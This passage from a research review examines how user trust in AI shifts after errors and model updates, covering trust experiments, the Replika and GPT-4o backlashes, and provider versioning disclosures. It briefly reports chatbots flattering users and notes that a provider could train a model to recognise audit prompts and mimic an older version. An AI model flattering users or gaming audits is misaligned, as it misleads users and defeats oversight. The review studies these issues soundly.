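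The entomologists who saw the classifier's correct labels first lost much more trust than those who saw the wrong labels first gained. If they had judged the classifier by the share of correct labels so far, their ratings would have changed about equally in both orders, because that share falls from 100 to 47.5 per cent when the correct labels come first and rises from 0 to 47.5 per cent when the wrong ones do. In written comments, 21 of the 28 who started with correct labels said their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who started with wrong labels, only 8 said their trust had risen, and 11 expressed strong distrust.

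This supports the claim that trust is harder to build after a bad start than to lose after a good one. But the classifier may also not have deserved much trust, because even after improving from 0 to 47.5 per cent accuracy it was wrong more than half the time, which makes it of little use to an entomologist. The experiment would have been more persuasive if the system had ended up good enough to use.

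The timing of a single error matters too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played the role of a military operator or a social media moderator and watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either mild or severe, and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

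Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, so timing alone made little difference. The combination of timing and severity mattered more. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe final mistake and 3.35 after a mild one. The paper overstates the effect of severity alone. It attributes 4 per cent of the variation in ratings to severity, after allowing for the other factors, but its test statistic implies about 1 per cent.

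Freel and colleagues attribute the result to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. But they asked about trust only once, and people who saw the mistake first could have regained trust over the 13 correct classifications that followed, while people who saw it last had no such chance. Repeated ratings, like those in the insect study, would show whether the early mistake initially reduced trust as much as the late one.

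### When an update changes the system

None of these experiments involved a new version of the AI. An update adds a complication because people may have learned when to rely on the old version. Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the source of the compatibility scores described earlier. According to the summary in Wang and Yin's *Watch Out for Updates* (2023), people made significantly worse decisions when an update introduced errors in cases that the old version had handled correctly.

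An invented example shows how this can happen even when the new version is more accurate. Suppose a factory's AI checks 80 round parts and 20 square ones a day. It is always right about round parts and always wrong about square ones. The inspector learns to accept its verdict on round parts and check every square one personally, so together they get all 100 right. An update then corrects the AI's errors on square parts but introduces errors on 10 of the round ones. The AI's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but the inspector still accepts its verdict on every round part, so their combined accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent. A drop in the inspector's trust after the update would have prevented some of these errors.

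Wang and Yin tested whether people react when an update changes an AI's explanations but not its recommendations. In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. The AI gave a verdict on each mushroom and highlighted the two features that contributed most to that verdict. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. For the next 15, all participants received the same verdicts, but the highlighted features differed between groups. They always matched those the old version would have chosen in one group, about 60 per cent of the time in another and about 10 per cent of the time in the third.

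The size of the change did not reliably affect how much people said they trusted the AI or how often they followed it. Many participants hardly noticed the change, which limits how far this result shows that they were indifferent to it. Those whose explanations had changed most rated the change only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those whose explanations had stayed the same, and the confidence interval included zero.

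In a second experiment, people judged whether borrowers would fail to repay loans, a task where most people have some idea of what matters. Stated trust rose when the new explanations fitted those ideas better, for example by citing income instead of the month of the loan, and fell when they fitted worse. How often people followed the AI still did not reliably change, so an update can affect stated trust without a matching change in reliance. In both experiments everyone knew that an update had happened, so the results provide little evidence about silent changes.

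Among the 98 people in the mushroom experiment who had understood the old version best, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations were more likely to think the AI had become more accurate, even though they had received no feedback on its accuracy. Some users seem to take change itself as a sign of improvement.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, found that people often accept an update that makes a system worse. The 280 participants whose data they analysed trained a simulated agent to collect coloured balls on a grid and avoid lava. After they corrected some of its moves, the system offered an updated agent. Three of the four groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could do harm.

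When the demonstration used the same board on which people had made their corrections, people identified harmful updates only 42.0 per cent of the time and chose the worse agent the rest of the time. When it used a board on which the two agents' scores differed most, they chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Whether an update was harmful depended on the average score over 18 boards. An agent could do better on the one board people saw and worse on the others, so choosing it may have been sensible given what they saw. A provider can create the same problem by demonstrating that an update fixes a well-known complaint without showing the tasks that have become worse.

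In a more recent study, *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tracked the trust of 15 people as they used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. An observer secretly added flaws to some of the chatbot's answers. After 16 of the 25 degradations, the participant's estimated trust did not change. Ding and colleagues conclude that people more often absorbed a degradation than registered it.

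That estimate depends mostly on whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answer (about 85 per cent of the weight) and only slightly on how they rated it. Someone who noticed a flaw but accepted the answer anyway could look almost unaffected. The study was also small and designed to test the software rather than to draw general conclusions about users. The effect of corrections still deserves a larger experiment, since they raised the trust estimate in five of nine cases but lowered it in three, perhaps by revealing flaws that people had missed.

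### Who notices, and what is at stake

The results are easier to reconcile if an error lowers trust only when someone notices it. In the betting experiment, participants learned after every question whether the AI had been right. In the chatbot and grid experiments, they had to work it out themselves and often missed the decline.

In the worked example, if a system fails in 10 per cent of interactions and the user notices every failure, average trust settles at 0.60. If the user notices only 40 per cent of the failures and counts the rest as successes, average trust settles at 0.80, even though the system fails just as often and the trust asymmetry is equally strong.

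In the insect study, the order of the errors made no significant difference to people without training in entomology, who trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest that these novices could not recognise the errors, and might react as experts do if they could. This would help explain why programmers complained about Claude Code, while other users might not notice a system's decline. Users who know least about a subject, and so most need a reliable answer, may also be the slowest to lose trust in an unreliable system.

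The evidence on stakes is weaker. In the image experiment, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 points in the social media role, compared with no mistake. The drop in the social media role was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Freel and colleagues take this as evidence that people are less forgiving when more is at stake. But each condition had only about 23 people, and the analysis found no significant interaction between the role and the kind of mistake, so the true drops could easily be the same size. Severity did matter overall, and it remains plausible that people react more strongly to errors with serious consequences, but this comparison does not establish that the role matters.

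### Whether an explanation helps

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a test of explained and unexplained changes. A simulated AI identified shapes for one group of 150 people and animals for another group of 150. Half of the items were familiar, such as circles or dogs, so people could see whether the AI was right. The other half were invented shapes or obscure animals, so people had to decide whether to believe the AI. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time in the first ten trials, 20 per cent in the next ten and 80 per cent in the last ten.

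On a scale from 1 to 7, the bad phase lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Before the last phase, the AI apologised to one group in each task, denied responsibility to another, promised a third it would do better and told a fourth that its model had been updated. The fifth group received no message. The table shows how much each message changed final trust relative to no message, calculated from the paper's comparisons between groups.

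| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| "Model updated" | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Without a message, ten trials of better performance restored only part of the lost trust, whereas trust ended above its original level when people received the update message. So trust can recover as quickly as it fell if people have a reason to think that the earlier errors no longer count. The AI performed identically in every group, so the difference is good evidence that the message itself had an effect.

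The other messages are harder to judge because each group had only 30 people. The standard error of the differences between groups for shapes was 0.18 points, so by the formula for minimum detectable drift, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.5 points or more. Fewer differences would reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons. An apology may well be better than silence, but an advantage of about 0.3 points was too small to establish with this experiment.

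The messages also did more than explain. Each one began by acknowledging that people's trust had fallen and ended with a hope that they could trust the AI again. The update message said only that something had changed, not what had gone wrong. It came after a bad phase and just before a real improvement, so it was good news. For many users of real systems, the update instead causes the problem. Telling them that the model has been updated might identify the cause without giving them any reason to expect better.

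The comparison between messages concerns stated trust. Pareek and colleagues measured reliance separately, by how often people agreed with the AI about unfamiliar items. The odds of agreement were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly. Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would then agree about 62 per cent of the time. People were using the AI's performance on familiar items to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones, but this result does not show whether the update message made them rely on the AI more.

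Political scientists have tested more directly whether giving a reason for a reversal reduces disapproval of it. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz had Americans read about a president who threatened to use force and then backed down, or about one who stayed out of the conflict from the start. The country stayed out in both cases, but people disapproved more of the president who had reversed position. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz found that this extra disapproval shrank when the president said new information had justified the change.

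The design separates the penalty for changing position from dissatisfaction with the final position. A comparable chatbot experiment would give one group a chatbot that never offers medical advice and another group a chatbot that offers it for a week and then stops. If the second group trusted the final version less, the reversal would be the cause.

The analogy is limited as evidence about AI, though. Voters judge a person who chose to break a commitment, whereas a chatbot may change because of an unintended bug. A president who cites new information gives voters a reason to think the reversal was right, while a company that explains a bug admits an error. Everyone in the political experiments also knew about the reversal, but chatbot users may not notice a change until the company explains it. The explanation could then lower their trust, as some of the corrections in the chatbot study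 did. Finally, the political experiments measured approval of a hypothetical president, which is different from reliance on a tool for daily work.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to explained and unexplained reversals by a chatbot between versions. It is therefore plausible but untested that unexplained reversals by chatbots reduce trust more than explained ones. A direct test would give everyone the same old version and then the same new one, and vary only whether they were told nothing, that the model had changed, or why it had changed. It would also need a group that was told the model had changed when it had not, to measure how much the notice itself affects trust.

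Such an experiment would need to be larger than most of the experiments described here. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, as they did in the shape and animal tasks, detecting a difference of 0.3 points with 80 per cent power takes about 175 people per group, or 700 for four groups. It should also last for weeks and record what people do as well as what they say. Participants in these experiments typically used an unfamiliar AI in a single session, and they were far less attached to it than the people who grieved or protested when a company changed a chatbot they used every day.

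## How users responded to real changes at Replika and ChatGPT

Replika is a companion app in which each user creates a character and talks to it as a friend, mentor, partner or spouse. About half of users are in a romantic relationship with their character. In February 2023 Replika's parent company, Luka, removed a feature that many users valued. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users knew. Users protested both changes, and researchers have studied their reactions mainly through online posts.

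### Erotic role play at Replika

Erotic role play let paying Replika subscribers flirt and exchange sexual messages with their character. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company removed it. On 3 February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play worldwide without alerting users.

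Replika companions began replying "let's change the subject" to conversations they used to go along with. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes corporate-sounding scripts, some with a legal tone, that appeared when a user typed a trigger word. Users called their companions "lobotomized". They did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some people on the free plan, who had never had the affected feature, also said their companion's personality had changed.

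On 24 March Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February, but not newer users, go back to their original companion, with erotic role play restored. Luka may have adjusted its filters several times in the preceding weeks, so the "update" was probably a series of changes.

### What the Replika posts can show

In 2026, De Freitas and colleagues published a newer version of their study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, adding ChatGPT. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two companies' updates. The share of negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13 to 38 per cent. About 20 per cent of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these are language markers, not clinical assessments.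 *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, also cautions that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

The 2024 version gives more detail about Replika and a different baseline for negative posts. It covers 12,793 posts by 3,784 users in January and February 2023. Its daily counts imply that about 25 per cent of posts were negative before the update and 38 per cent afterwards, a rise of 13 percentage points, compared with 25 in the other version. The two versions cover different dates and may have used different software to classify the posts. Both show a rise in negative posts, but its size evidently depends on how the researchers selected and classified the posts.

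Two comparisons in the 2024 version make it unlikely that the rise was a seasonal pattern or a normal response to any update. Averaged by day, the negative share rose by 11 points after 3 February 2023, but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. It also fell by 4 points after another update, Ask Replika, in June 2023. The 2023 and 2022 averages lie 1.84 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.84), which is a very large difference. But these are standard deviations of daily figures, and averaging all the posts in a day removes most of the variation between people, so d is a poor guide to how strongly a typical user reacted.

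The negative share stayed above its earlier level on all but one day until the data end in late February, so the study cannot show how long the reaction would have lasted or whether the 24 March offer ended it.

The rise in negative posts could also reflect a change in who was posting. The forums had about 93 posts a day before the update and 374 after it, and negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. If the people behind the usual 93 posts carried on exactly as before, with 23 negative posts a day, 42 per cent of the other 281 posts would have to be negative to give the same total. That is easy to believe of people who came to the forums because of the update. The figures are good evidence that the change upset many people, but not that the average user became more negative. Testing that would require following the same accounts before and after the update.

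### When a companion seems to be someone else

De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction through identity continuity, which they define as the perceived consistency of a companion's persona over time. In their account, a change in behaviour leads users to conclude that the original companion is gone, which leads to mourning and worse mental health. They also expected users to think less of the product, as people did when Coca-Cola changed its recipe, but they treat this as a well-known effect of making any product worse.

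A survey soon after the removal fits this account. As *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises it, the more users thought their companion's identity had changed, the more they mourned and the worse their well-being was. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since people already grieving may be more likely to say that their companion has become a different person. The team therefore also ran controlled experiments, including one on the option to restore the original companion and one on updates that improve an app.

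Another of their surveys measured mourning separately from disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist, and to rate their reactions on a 100-point scale. Average mourning was 64.0 for Replika, compared with 46.6 for a favourite brand (d = 0.57) and 74.8 for a pet (d = −0.45). Users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app but to be about as disappointed by the loss of either (74.9 for Replika and 75.4 for the app), so measuring disappointment alone would not have distinguished the two.

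These are predictions about an imagined loss, and the participants were not typical of the public. Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the company's official forums. In a separate survey, 101 users from Reddit rated their relationship with Replika above one with a close friend but below one with a close family member. The researchers noticed that this group felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and suggested that they might be more reclusive than average.

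Perceived identity differs from behavioural continuity. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) separates whether a technical system continues from whether its user still experiences the same companion. The theory, written mainly for robots, groups the relevant information into how the user recognises the companion (by its voice, for example), what it is usually like, and what it is in relation to this particular user. People do not weigh these equally, and a shared joke may matter more to them than a hundred stored facts.

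The measured change in an AI's behaviour can differ widely from the change a user feels. Suppose a companion sends 1,000 messages a month, and 20 of them say good night with a pet name from the first week of the relationship. If an update changes only those 20, 98 per cent of the messages stay the same, and almost any test of average behaviour would show continuity. The user may still feel that someone else is writing. An update that replaced the whole model but kept the good-night messages might disturb the same user less.

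Ru presents the theory as a set of predictions, one of which is that changing the information that matters most to a relationship will harm the sense of sameness more than an equal amount of change elsewhere, even when users are equally attached. If this is false, attachment and overall similarity would explain the reactions without a separate concept of identity. Ru also suggests testing whether many small changes can add up to a loss of identity that no single one would cause. When measuring behaviour, comparing each version with a fixed reference version solves the same problem.

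### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. On 7 August it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade* quotes him as saying that the company would watch usage while it considered how long to offer older models. He gave no end date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

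In the ChatGPT part of their study, De Freitas and colleagues found that the share of negative posts rose from 20 to 33 per cent. About 15 per cent of the posts expressing the loss of an attachment mentioned mental health. Some Replika users and some ChatGPT users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". In *Technological mourning after AI updates*, Donard and Ribeiro (2026) propose the term "technological mourning" for what users went through in August 2025. Users also discussed model updates and loss outside that month's protest. Coping with them was one of the six main themes that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) identified in posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners.

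The most detailed study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of complaint it contained, and their labels closely matched.

| Content of post | Posts | Share of all 1,482 |
|---|---|---|
| Relational attachment, such as calling GPT-4o a companion | 402 | 27% |
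| Instrumental dependency, such as work built around GPT-4o | 192 | 13% |
| Both of these | 93 | 6% |
| None of the ten codes | 871 | 59% |

The 27 per cent is a share of posts that carried a slogan for keeping the model, so it does not estimate how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. Only 381 accounts wrote the 1,482 posts, an average of nearly four each, so a few very active people could have changed the percentages considerably. Most posts matched none of the codes, but about two thirds of those that matched at least one expressed attachment.

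People who relied on GPT-4o for work described a practical loss. They had learned its quirks and built their methods around its output, and some found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable. One called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business". A newer model can be better on average and still cause this harm, for the same reason that a more accurate update can produce negative flips (errors on cases the old version got right).

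In many posts, users objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Lai used lists of phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 on how strongly it described a loss of choice, then checked whether the scores were related to mentions of users' rights. Lai concludes that forcing the change on people was a key reason private grievances became a collective protest over rights.

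This conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Lai describes the results as associations in the methods section, because the posts came from one short period and nobody varied whether users had a choice. The two measures are also close in meaning. The lists share no phrases, but a person who complains that OpenAI took away their choice is close to claiming a right to choose. The posts show that loss of choice was a grievance in its own right, but not how many people would have protested if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available from the start.

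### What complaints can and cannot detect

Complaints in these two cases were a reliable sign that something had changed. Replika users also described the change accurately, because anyone could see a scripted refusal in a single reply. The claim that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o is harder to check, since coldness depends on tone, the subject of the conversation and what the user expects.

In the August 2025 conversations that Kirgis and colleagues analysed, the GPT-5 alias showed far more harmful behaviour, such as flattery, than helpful behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the model having simply become stern, but it does not refute users' accounts. A model can agree with everything a person says in a flat, businesslike tone, and it can flatter people a lot but still less than its predecessor did. The test also used the API, so its results may not reflect what people experienced on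 the ChatGPT website.

Users also knew that they had a new model, and this knowledge can affect how they judge its replies. Researchers could remove this influence with a blind comparison. They could collect both models' replies to the kinds of messages people send to a companion, then ask regular users which reply in each pair is warmer, without saying which model wrote it. If users prefer GPT-4o's reply 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, a test with about 194 independent pairs would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference. Pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both replies would serve as a null test.

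Even a well-run blind test of single replies could miss what people had lost. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for whom neither GPT-5 nor a fresh GPT-4o with no history could replace their companion. A fresh copy has the same weights, so no test of the model alone would detect a change. For these users, the companion was the model together with months of conversation and the habits that had grown out of them. A fair test would have to give both models that history.

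Complaints are therefore most useful as a reason to start measuring. Counting the accounts that complain is better than counting posts, since a few people can write many posts. Independent reports of the same new behaviour from users who did not know about an update are much better evidence of a change than a thousand posts repeating a phrase that is already circulating. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence that nothing changed, since people can miss large changes, as Wang and Yin's participants did.

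### Why the two cases cannot isolate the effect of an explanation

Replika's users got no warning and at first no reason for the change, and the negative share of posts rose by 25 percentage points. OpenAI publicised GPT-5 in advance, and the negative share rose by 13 points. The cases differ in too many other ways to show whether notice or an explanation caused the smaller rise.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
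|---|---|---|
| Product | Companion app, often used for romance | General assistant that some people used as a companion |
| Change | Companion began to refuse intimacy | New model replaced the old one |
| Notice | None | New model advertised in advance |
| Pace | Abrupt | Abrupt |
| Choice at the time | None | None for most users |
| Way back | After about seven weeks, for users who had joined before 1 February | Announced the next day, for paying users |
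| Negative posts, before and after | 13% and 38% | 20% and 33% |

Any of these differences could explain the gap. Harvard Gazette attributes the stronger shift at Replika to the app's focus on intimate relationships, and that explanation is at least as plausible as the lack of notice. Some users experienced the refusals as a romantic rejection, and a reason from Luka might not have made them much easier to bear. The quick promise to restore GPT-4o could also have calmed users on the ChatGPT forum during the 30 days the researchers counted.

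"Announced" is also too broad a category. A company can advertise a new model without making clear that the old one will disappear, and the user who lost a creative partner complained of getting no notice. A notice with a date gives people time to prepare, an explanation gives them a reason, and a choice lets them avoid the change. OpenAI announced GPT-5 when it launched, but removed the option to stay with the old model.

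Clear notice does not necessarily prevent grief. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Anthropic gave two months' notice before it shut off access to three Claude 3 models. Admirers in San Francisco still held a funeral, with eulogies and a "necromantic resurrection ritual". The event was partly playful and its guests were not typical users, so it shows only that notice did not stop some people from mourning in public.

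Other research suggests that how a company handles a change matters, but again does not isolate the effect of explaining it. Ru cites an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions in which poor support during the transition was associated with worse immediate responses. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) argue that users get no closure when an update, a safety measure or a shutdown ends a relationship. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of their paper on OpenAI's developer forum, endings that users chose generally brought more closure than abrupt ones imposed by the platform. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies explain what is changing and whether it is permanent. This is sensible advice, but people who choose to leave may already be less attached, so the difference in closure does not show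 what an explanation alone would do.

Replika may have had better cases for studying unexplained change. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a legal paper, mentions that Replika's frequent updates have also led to an "unexplained loss" of companions' earlier personalities. Comparing those updates with similar ones that the company explained would be more informative than comparing Replika with ChatGPT. Ru proposes a cleaner experiment that changes only the description and keeps everything the user can perceive the same. One group would hear that their companion had continued after a repair, and another that it was a newly made copy. Any difference in whether people thought it was the same companion would then come from what they had heard.

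All of this evidence also comes from people who chose to post. De Freitas expects them to react more extremely than the average user, but in the same direction. A company could check this by giving the same survey to a random sample of its users, including those who never post, before and after an update.

The cases provide little evidence about trust asymmetry either. After the Ask Replika update, the share of negative posts fell by 4 percentage points, much less than the 11-point rise after the loss of erotic role play. But nobody has shown that the two changes mattered equally to users, and the posts measure mood, which can worsen without any loss of trust.

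### Losing a character and losing trust in accuracy

A person can grieve for GPT-4o without thinking that GPT-5 gives wrong answers. One user in Lai's sample wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and compared it to clever people who are unpleasant. Other ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5 was slower or made things up more often. Most trust experiments study this kind of loss.

Losing trust in a system's answers and losing a companion call for different remedies. Someone who has stopped believing the answers can check later ones and regain confidence if they are right. Correct answers don't help someone who misses a particular manner or a shared history, and may even confirm that the companion has become a different kind of thing. De Freitas and colleagues therefore proposed restoring the original, arguing that users who can go back are less likely to believe they have lost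 their companion. One Xiaohongshu user described laughing and crying when GPT-4o returned.

Restoring a character does not necessarily restore users' confidence in the company that controls it. Jane, a ChatGPT user interviewed by Al Jazeera, was relieved to have GPT-4o back but still feared future changes. Her fear was realistic, since OpenAI had promised only to monitor GPT-4o usage and removed the model again about six months later. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* reports a study by the universities of Surrey and Cardiff that analysed 1,131 Replika forum posts and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Respondents who thought the company had more control over their companion tended to feel more vulnerable in the relationship, but this correlation does not show that one caused the other.

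The remedies can also conflict. De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that alter a chatbot's warmth, but some of the warmth that people valued in GPT-4o may have come from the same tendency to please that led OpenAI to roll back its April update. Keeping that character unchanged would give continuity to people who were attached to it, but would leave them with a model more likely to tell them that a bad idea was a good one.

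## What providers and regulators record about changes

A safety evaluation describes the system that someone tested. Before relying on it, a user needs to know whether the provider still runs that system. For *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, researchers looked for the answer in the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. They checked three things:

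- whether the documents identify the exact version that the provider evaluated
- whether the API shows which version is answering
- whether the provider explains which changes in behaviour make it repeat an evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims

None of the 13 met all three criteria.

The team also ran four small tests of deployed systems. They examined replies that steer users towards something safer without refusing, compared endpoints for the open model DeepSeek V3, compared languages within one deployment, and sent prompts under deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four. Only the 30-day test concerns change over time, and a different answer there need not mean an update, because a server's workload can alter answers even at temperature zero. The team accept that they cannot clearly attribute the variation to a cause, since no public record links the running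 system to the one the provider evaluated.

### Where the public record stops

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine model developers in more detail. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot.

| What the developer makes public | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results as figures | 7 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
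| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, so a customer cannot tell which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to providing this information. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious, but that score may not describe the model customers use.

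Matching model names across hosts is even harder. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one alias that led to two systems that behaved differently. About one in ten refusals from one system, and none from the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the caller cannot find out which.

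An audit of public documents measures only what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company may keep an exact internal record of every version and publish none of it. A published snapshot name does not prove that the server runs that snapshot, because the name in an API response is the provider's own claim. Such an audit also cannot show how often systems change without notice. The scores involve judgement as well. In Abraham and Bucknall, one person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked the evidence without scoring it again. For one item, the paper gives both three and four as the number of developers that document changes in a version's behaviour.

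### Promises about availability and about behaviour

A promise to keep a model available does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` in service for 19 months while ten documented releases changed the model behind it.

In its retirement policy as of 18 November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants such as chat and Codex models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API three months later, on 14 January 2027. Neither looks like a specialised variant, and OpenAI's page gives no reason for the shorter notice. Customers who had planned on six months' notice have half that time to test a replacement.

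OpenAI promises less about behaviour. In 2025, it told developers in *Backward compatibility* that changes in behaviour between snapshots "should be expected" and classed them as compatible changes. Its changelog sometimes describes such changes. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a bug that weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it had released three days earlier. The model names stayed the same, but OpenAI told customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The 7 October entry for `chat-latest` gives the date of a new snapshot but doesn't describe how its answers differ. The changelog listed no further update to that alias up to 13 November.

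OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026 that includes changes to how assistants should handle false premises. The revision documents a change in OpenAI's intentions, and only tests can show whether a model's behaviour changed with it.

Anthropic promises more about behaviour and less about availability. In May 2026, it promised to keep the weights behind each model ID fixed, but not all the software around them. In June, it promised in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Its API release notes mostly do not help explain why a model's answers have changed. The entries for 19 May, for example, announce new ways to connect tools and run agents, which developers need to know about for other reasons.

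Google's Gemini aliases update automatically, and Abraham and Bucknall found that Google's safety reports name a model family, such as Gemini 3 Pro, instead of a snapshot. However, the report on Gemini 3.1 Pro compares that model's refusal rates with those of Gemini 3 Pro, so customers can learn about a shift they might otherwise have to discover themselves.

Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, also publish system prompts. Readers can compare dated versions and spot a new instruction, as happened with Grok. But they cannot confirm that the service uses the published text, and they cannot learn about the weights, filters or routing from a prompt.

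### Identifiers for the exact system

In software security, people check whether two files are the same by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from the files' contents. Any alteration to a file produces a different hash. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) propose a similar standard for hosted AI. They call a safety claim "bound" if the system's identifier refers to the same configuration everywhere and for as long as people rely on the claim. The configuration includes the weights, prompts, filters, settings, serving software and hardware. If an auditor measures a refusal rate in March and the provider then replaces a filter without changing the system's name, the claim is no longer bound, and nobody can tell from the name whether it is still true.

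The nearest existing identifier was OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code that came with each answer and which OpenAI described as identifying the backend configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt from the same account every time, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Even the most stable model name, the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37 different codes, and `gpt-4.1` returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of any model name's responses.

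These results show that the fingerprint cannot prove that a system has stayed the same. They don't show that its behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not documented exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new one might reflect a server change with no effect on answers. A customer could still have used fingerprints as a clue to which snapshot had answered. Of the 129 fingerprints from the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, 121 also appeared under the alias `gpt-4o`, which then pointed to that snapshot. No fingerprint from the May or November snapshots appeared under another model name.

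OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature, so log-probability tracking cannot be used to monitor it. For customers who want to keep their own record, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) recommends saving the model name returned with every response, because dated names resolved consistently while aliases moved. This would catch a switch between snapshots, but not a change made under the same name.

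Ristea and Mavroudis describe two stronger methods. In cryptographic attestation, the provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware, which signs each answer together with a code for the exact weights and settings in use. Any change to these produces a different code. This method requires special hardware, the provider's cooperation and some trust that the provider set the system up honestly. The second method identifies the system from its answers, as the statistical tests described earlier do. Outsiders can use it without permission, but the result is only a probability, and a provider that recognised the test prompts could train a new version to answer them as the old one did.

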